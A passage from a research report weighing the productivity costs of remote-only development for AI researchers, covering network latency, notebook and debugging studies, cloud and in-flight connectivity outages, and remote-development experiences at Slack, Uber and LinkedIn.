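| What crosses the network | One picture each time the code runs | The numbers or a summary, usually once | Every visible response |
| Hovering and brushing | Not possible | No network wait | At least one round trip for each update |
| Zooming | Change the code and run it again | No network wait unless it needs more detail | At least one round trip |
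| A new plot | One round trip plus drawing time | One round trip plus time to send the data | One round trip plus drawing time |
| When the connection drops | The picture stays visible | The plot keeps working with the data it has | The picture freezes |

Heer and colleagues tested linked plots on a 2021 laptop and found that updates typically took 1 to 10 ms, even when the database ran inside the browser. The in-browser database prepared its summaries within a second for datasets of up to 10 million rows. Fifty training runs with 100,000 recorded steps each come to 5 million rows, so a researcher could compare all their loss curves in the browser.

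Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, are a harder case. If one layer produces 4,000 numbers for each word, a million words yield 4 billion. At two bytes each, they take 8 gigabytes, twice the browser database's memory limit. Heer and colleagues suggest that a remote server could summarise such data first and send only the summary, so later updates wouldn't need the network. The summary would still be in the laptop's memory, and a company would have to decide whether its rules allow that.

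None of these experiments compared the three ways of showing a remote plot, so their results apply to AI researchers only by inference. Network delay affects the streamed desktop most, because hovering and brushing wait for the network every time. Even so, a response would rarely take the 520 ms of Liu and Heer's slow sessions, which would require something like an overloaded server or a satellite link. If brushing takes 20 ms on the server and the round trip to Dublin takes 116 ms, the response takes 136 ms plus the time to compress and decode the picture. That is over the 100 ms target but about a quarter of 520 ms. With a server in the same city, the response would take about 25 ms plus compression and decoding. Liu and Heer tested no brushing delays between 20 and 520 ms, so their results don't show how much a typical long-distance connection would hinder a researcher.

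A browser plot avoids the delay only if the data is on the laptop. Some browser plots send each selection back to the server and wait for new numbers, so they would lag much as a streamed desktop does.

A researcher who receives plots as static images can't hover over points or brush them. In *Charting EDA*, Wootton, Fox and colleagues (2024) watched 13 data professionals work in notebooks, first with static charts and then with interactive ones. Participants began to comment on relationships between variables earlier in the session when they had interactive charts, but practice could account for some of the change because they all used those charts second. Only one of 16 cases of panning and zooming revealed something that would otherwise have been hard to find. A researcher who would have made static plots on a laptop anyway loses little by making them on a server, apart from the time for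 a network round trip and for sending the image.

If delay reduces what AI researchers discover, it is more likely to do so when they explore activations than when they do routine checks of training runs. Checking whether a loss curve has levelled off takes one plot and perhaps one zoom, and Liu and Heer found no significant drop in remarks based on a single plot. Exploring activations often involves brushing, where the researcher points at a word in one panel and watches several others change. A coding agent on the server could take over some of the routine work by drawing 20 plots and returning them together, much like Wu and colleagues' side-by-side layout. It would help less when the researcher has to see one answer before knowing what to ask next.

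## Studies of notebooks, debugging and local tools

Researchers do much of this exploring in notebooks. A notebook consists of cells, each holding a few lines of code. When the researcher runs a cell, the browser sends the code to a kernel, a program that executes it and keeps the results in memory for later cells. The kernel can run on the laptop, but remote-only development puts it on a server, so each run takes at least one network round trip. Logs of notebook use show how often people would have to wait for that round trip, and interviews show what other problems they have.

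### What people find difficult in notebooks

In *What's Wrong with Computational Notebooks?*, Chattopadhyay, Prasad and colleagues (2020) watched five data scientists at Microsoft as they worked, interviewed 15 from various companies and surveyed 156 more. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, from loading data to turning a notebook into a finished product. Participants described lost connections as a reliability problem. Someone who lost the connection while adding records to a database might save only some of them, and might not notice.

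The survey also asked how difficult people found 20 activities. Using a notebook locally was easy for 91 per cent and difficult for 4 per cent, while using one in the cloud was easy for 63 per cent and difficult for 15 per cent. This is a rare direct comparison of local and remote work, but respondents may have been thinking of accounts and set-up as well as delay. Many more respondents had difficulty putting notebooks into production (64 per cent) and exploring a notebook's history (60 per cent) than using notebooks in the cloud.

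Some interviewees routinely moved files between machines. One repeatedly downloaded data from cloud servers to a local file and then uploaded it to the cloud again. Another copied code out of the notebook to debug it in an ordinary editor, then copied it back. Under remote-only development, the first habit would become a way around a security rule, although neither person was trying to avoid one.

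More recent observations suggest that many problems with notebooks are unrelated to whether they run remotely. Huang, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks*, watched 20 scientists, most of them graduate students, work on their own tasks for about 45 minutes each. Nearly all the tasks involved some debugging. One participant spent 15 minutes on a loop that had overwritten a column of data, because each attempt started from the data the last one had damaged. This would have happened whether the notebook ran on a laptop or a server.

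Researchers can lose time when an interruption clears the kernel's memory. One participant, whose dataset took two to three minutes to load, liked having to load it only once in a notebook. A dropped connection usually leaves the kernel running with the data still in memory. But if the server restarts, or the company shuts down idle notebooks to free their GPUs, the researcher has to load everything again.

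Companies have good reason to shut down idle notebook sessions. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three months of logs from Adobe's AI platform in 2021 and found that the GPUs reserved for notebooks were idle more than 81 per cent of the time. People spent most of their sessions writing code, reading results or doing something else.

### How often people run code

For *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (2025), Titov, Grotov and colleagues recorded 11 students and 9 professionals as they worked on a data analysis task, a machine learning task or both. The participants ran cells 9,207 times in more than 100 hours, or at most about 92 times an hour. An extra 116 ms per run to reach a server in Dublin would have added at most about 11 seconds of delay an hour.

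In 39 per cent of cases, people ran the same cell again instead of moving to another, typically after changing about 13 per cent of it. Titov and colleagues used a language model to label the purpose of these changes. Of the labels, 72.2 per cent were for correcting, adjusting or tidying code, and only 2.7 per cent were for creating or editing a plot. These label percentages are rough, because the model had a label in common with the researchers' agreed answer in only 55 per cent of the 400 cases they checked. However, people in the logs also seldom had a plot on the screen just before rerunning a cell. Slow plots may therefore affect a small part of ordinary notebook work, although someone studying a model's activations could spend much more time on plots.

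Work in notebooks that use GPUs also consists of short edits and short runs. Wu, Wang and colleagues collected 5,004 public AI notebooks for *LooseLeaf* (2026). Half of the cells that needed a GPU ran for about eight seconds or less. Using Titov and colleagues' logs, they also found that people typically typed for 9.5 seconds before running a cell. In a separate log, students who pasted in code from an AI assistant typically ran it 10.7 seconds later. A delay of a tenth of a second is small compared with either interval.

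Tasks in the Adobe logs were longer, with a median of two minutes. This is partly because the platform recorded activity only every 15 seconds and could not measure shorter tasks properly. The users also differed, since Adobe's staff were training models on a company platform, while many of the public notebooks came from Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions.

Thirty-seven per cent of the public notebooks never used a GPU, and those that did typically needed one for only a fifth of their cells. The other cells mostly prepared data, drew plots or handled routine set-up. These cells could run on a laptop if the data fitted there, but remote-only development moves them to a server.

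For the GPU cells, waiting for a GPU can matter far more than distance. If a platform takes the GPU away between runs, restoring the notebook's data on another one can take from seconds to minutes. The LooseLeaf system starts restoring the data while the user is still editing, and more than 95 per cent of GPU cells then begin within a second. As with other waits for GPUs, remote-only development adds this delay only if the laptop has a suitable GPU.

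### Debugging a job on eight GPUs

Many people train models without an interactive debugger, which pauses a program so that the user can inspect its variables. Some practitioners interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) relied on print statements, structured logs and small tests. Others used web services that track experiments. These methods work well on a server because the researcher only has to read the results, whereas an interactive debugger depends much more on the connection.

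Suppose a researcher is training a model on a server with eight GPUs, with one process per GPU. Each process handles its own share of the data, and after every training step the processes combine their results to keep all eight copies of the model the same. The numbers in process 3 suddenly become invalid, and the researcher wants to see which data caused this.

The researcher adds a line to the script that makes process 3 open a port (a numbered channel on which a program accepts connections) and wait for a debugger. All eight processes run the same script, and two of them can't normally listen on the same port, so the line has to take effect only in process 3.

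An editor on the laptop has to reach the debugger's port, but a firewall usually blocks direct connections to GPU servers. Opening the port to the whole network would be dangerous, because anyone who can connect to the debugger can run code inside the process and read the model's weights. The researcher therefore forwards the port with SSH, which opens a port on the laptop and sends its traffic to the server over an encrypted connection. If the GPU server is reachable only through a login machine, the connection has to pass through that machine too. A remote editor avoids port forwarding when its companion program runs on the same server as the job.

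Once the debugger has attached, the researcher sets a breakpoint at the line where the process should stop. Process 3 pauses when it reaches that line. The other seven processes continue until they need its results and then wait, though their GPUs may still appear fully busy. In recent versions of PyTorch, widely used software for training models, the wait is limited to ten minutes by default with Nvidia GPUs, after which the job normally fails. The researcher can raise the limit in advance, but a real fault will then also take longer to detect.

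Stepping through code one line at a time can take several messages per line. After each step, the editor fetches the process's stopping point, the list of variables and their values. If this takes five round trips, a server in Dublin adds about 0.6 seconds to every step, compared with 25 ms for a server in the same city. With pixel streaming, the editor also runs on the server, so these messages don't cross the network and the researcher waits for only one round trip and the picture processing. On a long-distance connection, pixel streaming could therefore be worse for typing but better for stepping through code.

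Many tools recover from a connection that drops for a few seconds. After a longer break, the debugger may detach and let process 3 run past the breakpoint, so the researcher can no longer inspect the program's state at that point. A text-based debugger running inside tmux can stay paused with its variables intact, but the ten-minute limit still applies to the other seven processes. After a 15-minute outage, the job would probably have failed, and the researcher would have to restart it, reload the data and wait for the fault to recur.

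### Which of these problems a laptop would solve

| Problem | Cause | Would working on a laptop help? |
|---|---|---|
| The editor can't reach the process without port forwarding | Distance and firewalls | Yes, if the job can run there |
| Each step waits for several round trips | Distance | Yes, if the job can run there |
| A lost connection ends the debugging session | Distance | Yes, if the job can run there |
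| Pausing one process holds up the others | Distributed training | No |
| The fault appears only with several GPUs | Distributed training | No |
| The code works on one machine but fails on another | Different software or file locations | No, and the laptop may be the reason |

Many faults in large training jobs are specific to distributed training. Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, classified 849 reported problems with three programs for training models on many GPUs. They found that 45.1 per cent of the symptoms were unique to such programs. Among problems with setting up communication between processors, the figure was about 95 per cent. In one example, a program worked on a single GPU but timed out on several, so a test on a laptop would probably have missed the fault.

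Frozen jobs are a small share of the reported problems. Hangs and stalls made up 3.5 per cent of the problems that Ma and colleagues found in the training and evaluation stage, and *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) also found hangs to be rare. But people seldom file a bug report when they have frozen a job themselves by pausing one of its processes, so these counts don't show how often debugging freezes a job.

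When a large job fails, engineers mostly read logs. *Plumbline* (2026) cites a study of 428 failures on a company's training platform, of which 89.9 per cent required someone to analyse logs by hand. Better logs could make this easier. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) describes plans for a tool that would diagnose time-outs using PyTorch's Flight Recorder, which logs recent communication between GPUs. Researchers can read such logs over almost any connection.

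Local work also creates problems. *An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs* examined 4,960 failures on a Microsoft platform and found that 48.0 per cent occurred in the program's interaction with the platform, mostly because the platform was set up differently from the developer's machine. The study examined 400 failures more closely and attributed 35 per cent to such differences. Most of the six developers interviewed tested a smaller version of the job on their own workstations before submitting it. The full job could then fail because a file was in a different place or a library was missing.

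*Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?* (2024) similarly warns that these errors can appear when people move a notebook to a cloud platform. Remote-only development could prevent many of them if researchers wrote and tested their code on servers set up like the training machines. The time saved would partly offset the time lost to delay, though none of these studies measured this saving.

*Plumbline* reports that failures during model evaluation, which often comes late in a job, made up 24 per cent of the 400 Microsoft failures but used 81 per cent of their GPU time. If awkward remote tools led researchers to skip a quick test, the company could lose far more GPU time than the test would have taken.

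### The tools left on the laptop

Programmers adapt their tools to their habits over years, and not all of these tools work well with files on a server. An editor extension that only changes colours can stay on the laptop, but one that checks code or runs tests usually has to run where the files are. The researcher must then install it again on the server, which may have no internet access or allow only approved software. Notebook extensions can be even harder to move. One of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' interviewees said that extensions for different notebook platforms were not compatible at all.

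Researchers also customise the shell, the program that interprets commands in a terminal. They give long commands short names and rely on a searchable history of past commands. Researchers can copy the settings file to the server in a minute, but some of its commands may refer to programs or folders that don't exist there. If the company replaces the server every week, they may also lose the history and have to repeat the set-up.

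A laptop's built-in file search covers code, notes and documents together, but it normally can't find files that exist only on the server. A remote editor can search the project there, but researchers may have to search in two places for a half-remembered comment that could be in either the code or their notes.

Copying and pasting can be a problem because the laptop and the server may have separate clipboards. Text copied inside a terminal program may stay on the server, and some companies block the clipboard to keep data from leaving. One participant in Huang and colleagues' study pasted unfamiliar code into ChatGPT in another window to get an explanation. If the clipboard had been blocked, that participant would have had to retype the code or use an assistant inside the protected environment.

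Desktop plotting programs open a window on the machine that runs the code, but servers often have no screen. Researchers may have to change their scripts to produce an image, a browser plot or a streamed window instead. Some of the people Chattopadhyay and colleagues interviewed exported their data to a separate visualisation program because plots in notebooks were hard to customise. With remote-only development, that program would also have to run on the server.

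Most of this time is lost at the start. If a researcher spends an eight-hour day setting up replacements and then uses them for 230 working days, the setup averages about two minutes a day. Spending 20 minutes every week setting up a rebuilt server would average about four minutes a day, and would probably be more annoying. Neither figure includes tools with no good replacement, which slow the researcher down for as long as the rule lasts.

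### Surveys of remote editing and tool choice

In JetBrains' 2022 survey *Remote Dev*, 53 per cent of developers had edited code on a remote machine. Of those who worked this way, 80 per cent connected by SSH and 45 per cent used a remote desktop. JetBrains sells software for remote editing, so its respondents may have been more interested in it than most developers. The survey also counted anyone who had ever edited code remotely, not just developers who were forbidden to edit it locally.

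*Pre-AI Baseline* (Balić 2026) reports a much lower figure for a narrower practice, the use of cloud editors, which run in a browser. Among 1,155 developers surveyed in July 2022, 4.3 per cent used one regularly and 16.0 per cent occasionally. The most common objection was dependence on the network, at 40.1 per cent, followed by performance, at 32.4 per cent. Most respondents did not use a cloud editor, so many of these objections describe problems they expected. Respondents gave cloud editors an average score of 5.9 on a scale from 0 (less productive than local editors) to 10 (more productive).

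Balić also found that developers who could choose their own tools were more satisfied with their editors, rating their willingness to recommend them at 8.44 out of 10, compared with 7.73 among the others. Employers who allow this choice may also be better in other ways, so the finding doesn't prove that taking it away would make people unhappy. There was no gap among users of Codeanywhere, the cloud editor whose newsletter was the main source of respondents. Remote-only development can also leave developers a good deal of choice if the company supports several editors on its servers.

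Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release. Researchers who now give much of their coding to agents may care less about the editor and instead miss the instructions and connections to other programs that they have set up for an agent on their laptop.

Even a current survey would have trouble measuring lost output. *DevEx in Action* (Forsgren, Kalliamvakou and colleagues) surveyed 219 developers, about a tenth of those invited. Developers with plenty of time for concentrated work felt 50 per cent more productive than those without it, but the survey did not check what they produced. It also collected all the answers at one time, so people who were happy at work may have rated both their concentration and their productivity higher.

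Self-reports are useful for identifying what annoys people and predicting workarounds. They can miss the effects of delays that people don't notice, as in Liu and Heer's experiment. They may also exaggerate rare events, because an afternoon lost to a broken connection is easier to remember than hundreds of short waits. Logs record pauses but rarely the reasons for them. A five-minute gap in Adobe's records could mean that someone was thinking, making coffee or trying to reconnect. To estimate lost output, a company would need to time similar tasks with and without local copies and check the quality of the results.

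## Outages and travel: records of lost connection

Providers' records are better evidence of lost connections than researchers' memories. Cloud companies publish reports on when a service failed, for how long and why, and network engineers have measured the connections on aircraft and trains. These records give a rough idea of how much working time could be lost, but they don't show what researchers did while waiting.

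### Services that must all work at once

Several services have to work before a remote-only researcher can write any code. The laptop reaches the internet through a home, hotel or office network, then connects to the company's gateway, usually a VPN. The researcher logs in through an identity provider, a service that checks people's identities for many other systems. A cloud region, a group of data centres in one area, supplies the servers, and a workspace service starts the researcher's environment on one of them. A new environment also has to fetch the code from a code host such as GitHub.

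If the services fail independently of each other, their availabilities multiply:

combined availability = network × gateway × identity provider × cloud region × workspace service × code host

If the five services other than the code host each work 99.9 per cent of the time, all five will be working at once 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 per cent, of the time. A working year of 230 eight-hour days has 1,840 hours, so the researcher would have no access for about 9 of them. If each service worked 99.5 per cent of the time, the loss would be about 46 hours.

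*GitHub SLA Tracker*, an unofficial site that estimates downtime from incident data, gives the code host an availability of 99.74 per cent for fetching and sending code in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, a researcher who needed all six services would lose about 14 hours a year instead of 9. But a colleague with the code on a laptop would lose the code host for the same five hours, so that loss isn't due to remote-only development. Both could also keep editing code they had already fetched.

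The formula overstates the loss when services fail together. If the identity provider and the workspace service both run in the cloud region that goes down, the researcher loses those hours only once. A backup connection also reduces the loss, unless the company's gateway is down. With home broadband and a phone connection that each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, the researcher would be without both for about seven seconds in a working year.

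### The October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services

One fault in a cloud region can affect several of these services. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a failure on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces its start to the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Several copies of an automated program kept these addresses up to date. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address. The program couldn't repair the record, so engineers repaired it by hand.

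AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but the system that manages its physical servers had lost track of many of those servers. It became overloaded trying to register them all again, and customers had trouble launching new servers until the following afternoon.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so a researcher who had left one on overnight could probably have kept working, although some connections through AWS's load balancers failed. A researcher whose company shut down idle servers every evening might have been unable to start one until 10:36 a.m. Pacific time or later. Some people also could not sign in between 11:51 p.m. and 1:25 a.m. Pacific time, which was 7:51 to 9:25 a.m. in London.

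A researcher with the code on a laptop could have kept editing and drawing small plots, but would have had as much difficulty as a remote-only colleague in launching a new GPU server in the affected region.

### The record of a hosted development service

GitHub Codespaces runs development environments on GitHub's servers, and developers connect to them from a browser, VS Code or a terminal. The service does much the same job as a company's remote workspaces, so its incident record is useful here. GitHub (2025) reported two failures of Codespaces in October 2025, and GitHub (2026) reported two more in February 2026. The other two failures in the table come from GitHub's *Incident with Codespaces* (2026) and a July notice from GitHub.

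| Date | Duration | What users could not do | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | 2 h 45 min | Create environments (40% of attempts failed on average) or resume them (23%) | Outage of an outside service needed to build environments |
| 29 October 2025 | 9 h 8 min | Connect; 90% errors on average, in all regions | Outage at an outside provider |
| 2 February 2026 | 5 h 40 min until full recovery | Create or resume environments in any region | Security policies applied to storage by mistake |
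| 12 February 2026 | 8 h 44 min | Create or resume environments in Europe, Asia and Australia; up to 90% failures | A change to permissions in a networking service |
| 9 March 2026 | 2 h 2 min | Create or resume environments in eastern Australia; up to 100% failures | Poor connection between GitHub's control systems and the servers |
| 14 July 2026 | 5 h 55 min, in two periods | Create environments; up to about 30% failures in the worst region | An abusive user took up the spare capacity |

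The effect on each person depended heavily on time and place. Only the failures of 29 October and 2 February overlapped with a nine-to-five day in California, for nearly 13 hours in total. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time would be down for less than two hours in a working year. Thirteen hours is an upper limit, because some attempts succeeded and most of the listed failures affected people who were starting or resuming an environment. Someone who had kept the same environment running since the previous day might not have noticed the February failure, so shutting down idle workspaces also makes researchers more vulnerable to outages.

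A second way to connect can let researchers keep working during an outage. GitHub reported that for several hours on 16 April 2026, users had trouble connecting to Codespaces from VS Code, while those using SSH had no such problem. On 9 February, sending and fetching code failed over HTTPS, the protocol that websites use, but still worked over SSH. GitHub described the same difference for an outage on 3 March, when about 40 per cent of requests to its website failed at the peak. A company that blocks SSH logins to stop researchers from copying files to their laptops also removes a way to keep working when the editor's connection fails.

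Some outages affect local and remote developers alike. On 17 August 2026, GitHub's website, sign-in, automated tests, code review and AI assistant were disrupted for 7 hours and 47 minutes, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. Developers with a copy of the code on a laptop or a working company server could still edit it and record changes, because Git, the program that tracks versions of code, keeps the project's history in each full copy. But they couldn't easily get the changes reviewed or tested through GitHub.

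GitHub has also attributed rapid growth in its traffic largely to AI-assisted development and coding agents. It reported nine incidents across all its services in May 2026, six in June and five in August, so the monthly counts don't show a steady rise. A sudden increase in agents run by an AI company's own researchers could use up capacity on its internal platform in much the same way, although the platform would not have to deal with abuse by outsiders.

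### Connections on aircraft

The oldest kind of in-flight internet uses geostationary satellites, which stay 35,786 kilometres above one point on the equator. A message travels up to the satellite and down to the ground, and the reply makes the same journey back, which takes about 0.48 seconds even at the speed of light. Low-orbit satellites such as Starlink's fly at about 550 kilometres, so the distance adds only a few milliseconds.

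Dreibholz, Michelinakis and Čičić (2026), in *A Sleepless Night over the Atlantic Ocean*, measured the connection on a flight from New York to Oslo in May 2025. Their laptop sent about ten small messages a second to a server in Oslo. Over the open ocean, the average round-trip time was mostly between 825 and 850 ms, consistent with a geostationary satellite link, and usually less than 2 per cent of messages were lost. Closer to Europe, the connection failed twice, for about 3 minutes near the Shetland Islands and then for about 15 minutes before the plane reached the Norwegian coast.

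At a round-trip time of 835 ms, an expert typist using pixel streaming would be almost six letters ahead of the screen. A debugger that needs five round trips per step would take more than four seconds to advance one line. Brushing would be nearly as slow as in the version Liu and Heer's pilot participants found unusable. A remote editor would feel slow only for tasks such as opening a file or running a cell.

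Low-orbit satellites remove most of this delay. In *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance*, Asad Ullah, Borgianni and colleagues (2025) recorded a median round-trip time of 62 ms on a flight from Honolulu to Japan and 23 ms on one from Munich to Helsinki. More than 99.4 per cent of messages got through on both flights. Over the Pacific, the time rose from about 19 ms near Tokyo to 86 ms at a distance of 4,900 kilometres. These figures cover only the link between the passenger and Starlink's ground station. The connection from there to the company's server adds more time, and may take longer than the satellite link if the aircraft is near Tokyo and the server is in Virginia.

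Asad Ullah and colleagues cite early 2025 results from the network-testing firm Ookla, in which Starlink, which uses low-orbit satellites, had a median round-trip time of 44 ms, compared with 703 to 757 ms for other providers. Most responses in Tolia and colleagues' test were still crisp at 66 ms, so low-orbit satellites make even pixel streaming practical on many flights.

More aircraft now have the faster service. Fierce Network's *Starlink is pushing in-flight Wi-Fi to new heights* quotes an analyst as saying that United Airlines was fitting Starlink to about 40 aircraft a month. Scandinavian Airlines, which operated Dreibholz and colleagues' flight, has also confirmed plans to adopt it. Measurements from 2025 may soon understate connection quality on many long-haul routes.

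### Trains and hotels

Trains can have worse connections than aircraft. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, published tests of mobile networks and on-board Wi-Fi on 24 railway lines. A connection counted as good if it reached 5 megabits a second for downloads and 1.5 for uploads, with a response time of 50 ms or less. EE met this standard in 42 per cent of the tests, the other three mobile networks in 17 to 21 per cent, and on-board Wi-Fi in 1 per cent.

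Test results varied widely by route. Streetwave's *Connectivity on Trains Measurement Study* (2026) reports that EE passed 82 per cent of tests on the short line from London Victoria to East Croydon, but only 31 per cent between London and Manchester and 9 per cent between Basingstoke and Coventry. Streetwave's staff mostly travelled each route once in each direction, so a busier train or different carriages could have changed the results.

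A researcher may still be able to work on a connection that fails this test. Response time was the most common reason for failure, and 80 ms would fail even though a terminal or remote editor works well enough at that speed. Depending on the network, Streetwave classified between 8 and 17 per cent of the substandard measurements as having no usable signal, which is very roughly 5 to 13 per cent of all measurements. These percentages don't show how long each gap lasted. A researcher using a remote editor might not notice six gaps of ten seconds, but a single gap of several minutes could end a debugging session.

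The on-board Wi-Fi between Liverpool and York appeared to be limited to about 1 megabit a second. That is far more than a terminal needs, but a one-megabyte image of a plot would take eight seconds to arrive. On some other routes the speed dropped sharply partway through the journey, apparently because passengers had a data allowance. Pixel streaming would use up such an allowance sooner than a terminal would.

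Better equipment can solve much of this. South Western Railway's Wi-Fi passed 83 per cent of tests on a stretch where the company was trialling transmitters beside the track. Ookla also found that British trains had some of the slowest Wi-Fi in Europe (ISPreview, *Ookla Finds UK Trains Deliver Some of the Slowest Wi-Fi Speeds*, 2025), so Britain is a poor guide to other countries.

Comparable measurements of hotel networks are hard to find. Even with perfect Wi-Fi, a researcher in a Hong Kong hotel using a server in Pittsburgh would face the 223 ms round trip that Satyanarayanan and colleagues reported. Moving the workspace to a nearer region would help, if the company allows its code there.

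### A year with six long trips

Suppose a researcher makes six long return trips a year and plans to work for five hours on each flight, a total of 60 hours. A remote-only researcher can use almost none of that time for coding if the aircraft has no internet, or if the company allows remote work only from approved fixed locations, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require at level 4.

With the connection that Dreibholz and colleagues measured, the time lost depends on the tools. Their two outages lasted about 18 minutes in total, out of roughly four and a half hours recorded. At that rate, the researcher would be offline for about 4 of the 60 hours. The highest rate in Titov and colleagues' logs was 92 notebook cell runs an hour. Running cells at that rate for the other 56 hours, with a delay of 835 ms per run, would add about 1.2 hours of waiting. With a remote editor, the total is about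 5 hours, plus the time lost to slower debugging, searching and file opening. With pixel streaming, the researcher might give up and lose most of the 60 hours.

On flights like those Asad Ullah and colleagues measured, the same calculation for a remote editor gives a loss of less than half an hour a year. This assumes that missing messages are the only interruptions and that the server is close to the ground station. So for this researcher, changing airlines could save more time than any improvement to the company's servers.

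These sums also assume that a colleague with the code on a laptop would be fully productive during the flight. That is less likely now that many researchers rely on coding agents, because most agents use a model on a distant server and would not work on an aircraft without internet. Neither researcher would have access to large training runs.

### How much of the time is really lost

A researcher without a connection can still read papers, write or plan the next experiment. Whether this makes up for the lost coding time depends on how much of that work the researcher would have done anyway. Suppose a researcher normally reads for five hours a week and spends ten hours of one week on flights out and back without internet. Doing the week's reading on the flights frees five hours for coding at a desk, so the researcher loses five hours of coding instead of ten. Over six such trips, the loss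 falls from 60 hours to 30.

The loss could fall further if reading and planning beyond the usual five hours still have some value. It could also be higher, because researchers have to download papers before take-off, and a strict company may keep internal reports and experiment notes on the servers along with the code.

Time offline is harder to fill during an unexpected outage than on a flight, so the same four hours could set a researcher back further. A researcher who loses the connection while tracing a fault may spend the next 20 minutes trying to reconnect, and afterwards has to remember which explanations were already ruled out. Providers often can't say at first how long a failure will last, so the researcher doesn't know whether to start something else.

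Coding agents on company servers can work during some of this time. Before boarding, a researcher can ask an agent to write tests or compare several versions of a training script, and then check the results after landing. The agent may misunderstand the task in the first ten minutes and waste the rest of the flight because nobody is there to correct it. An outage that stops the workspace may also stop the agent, as happened on 2 February 2026, when the same fault stopped both Codespaces and GitHub's coding agent.

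Researchers usually know about a flight days in advance, so they can save up reading, set tasks for an agent, and copy a project to their laptop the night before. They cannot do this for an unexpected outage, because once it starts they can no longer reach the files.

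## Accounts from software companies, AI developers and security specialists

Several software companies have moved development onto servers without a security rule requiring it, mainly because their code had outgrown laptops. Most report that work became faster. These gains offset some of the time lost to delays and outages.

### Slack's prepared servers

Engineers at the messaging company Slack used to edit and run parts of its web application on their laptops. Downloading a fresh copy of the code took nearly 30 minutes, and running it slowed everything else on the machine. In 2021 a new team moved this work to servers, as Slack describes in *Remote Development at Slack*.

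Slack keeps a pool of servers ready, each with a copy of the code that updates periodically. An engineer starts work by typing one command with the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code). The command reserves a server from the pool, puts the branch on it, installs anything missing and opens VS Code on the laptop, connected to the server over SSH. Meanwhile, another server starts up to refill the pool. The engineer can begin in under 90 seconds, and the server shuts down when the work is finished.

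Preparing the servers in advance saves about 12 minutes each time an engineer starts a new environment. The comparison is with an unprepared server, so it isn't evidence that servers are faster than laptops. The 12 minutes are better read as time lost to a badly run platform. An engineer who waited that long for a new environment every working day would lose 46 hours a year, about nine times what the frequent flyer with a remote editor loses to bad connections.

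The comparison with laptops is clearest for new employees. Slack reports that their first set-up fell from about an hour to minutes. Sylvestor George, who led the project, said in DX's podcast interview *Moving Slack's development experience to remote environments* that it fell from an hour and a half to five minutes. Engineers save most of this time only once. Shopify's *The Journey to Cloud Development* similarly reports that complex projects took about an hour to set up on a laptop but only minutes to bring up to date.

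Remote development also helps Slack's engineers day to day. They can keep several branches open on separate servers, whereas the old setup limited them to one change at a time. Some builds, which turn source code into a working program, also ran faster on the servers. One engineer could work on battery power for two or three hours, up from about one hour. Slack achieved some of these gains by doubling the size of each server, which also doubled the cost.

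During the trial, 30 per cent of the web application's engineers switched completely. Slack released the system to everyone in October 2021, and by the end of January 2022 more than 90 per cent had switched. George described these as backend engineers, who write the parts of the product that run on servers. Most switched by choice, and engineers who found the servers slow could have stayed on their laptops, so the switch is better evidence than the enthusiastic comments Slack quotes.

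The team also addressed some of the small inconveniences of moving off a familiar laptop. Engineers can have their own settings and scripts copied to each new server. The team added support for Emacs, a text editor, after its users complained, and later made each engineer's command history carry over between servers.

George told DX that the effect on productivity was hard to measure. A few volunteers ran the same tests on both kinds of machine and found the servers much faster, but most of the evidence was feedback. More than 400 engineers worked on the web application, enough for a proper comparison, but Slack didn't publish one.

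### Build times at Uber and LinkedIn

Uber's engineers share a few very large collections of code, the biggest with over 70 million lines. Uber's *Devpod* (2022) compares laptops with remote environments that have up to 48 processor cores. Long, complex builds ran 2.5 times as fast remotely, and more ordinary ones ran 1.8 times as fast. By November 2022, over 60 per cent of Uber's software engineers had adopted the remote environments.

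Part of the servers' advantage over laptops came from a problem that Uber could fix without moving any code. Git's command for listing changed files became slower on laptops as the code grew, until Uber changed how Git worked there. A comparison made before that change would have overstated the benefit of moving to servers.

The slides for LinkedIn's *Building in the Cloud with Remote Development* report that 90th-percentile build times improved by more than 70 per cent. According to LinkedIn's summary of the talk, initial set-up and building fell from 10–30 minutes to 10 seconds for most products. About 39 per cent of developers used the remote environments, but only about 28 per cent of builds ran there, so some developers were probably still building on their laptops part of the time.

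Faster builds would probably help AI researchers less. Most machine learning research uses Python, which normally runs without a separate build step, and a researcher who needs a powerful machine is probably using one already. Researchers may benefit more from the saving in set-up time, because research code often depends on dozens of libraries whose versions have to match.

Uber's experience with delay should also apply to machine learning researchers. The company runs its environments in Oregon, Virginia, the Netherlands, Mumbai and São Paulo so that engineers have a server fairly close by. Browser-based editors still caused problems, first because of lag and then because some were unstable, and Uber dropped one. Its cloud provider also limited the service to 99.5 per cent availability, which means about nine lost hours in a working year.

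To reduce these problems, Uber wanted an editor that would switch to the laptop whenever the remote environment failed. It also planned to make the server's files appear as a drive on the laptop, which would make them easier to move. Both ideas would help with outages but would break a remote-only rule, so an AI company that adopts the rule can't use the most obvious remedy for a lost connection, which is to work on the laptop.

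### Lost connections at Discord and a change of course at Stripe

Discord, which runs a chat service, required backend development to move off MacBooks by a set date. It brought the date forward because some of its software would not run on Apple's new processors. Discord is unusually open about the drawbacks, saying that nothing rivals the speed of working on the laptop itself and that the main problems after the move were delay and dropped connections.

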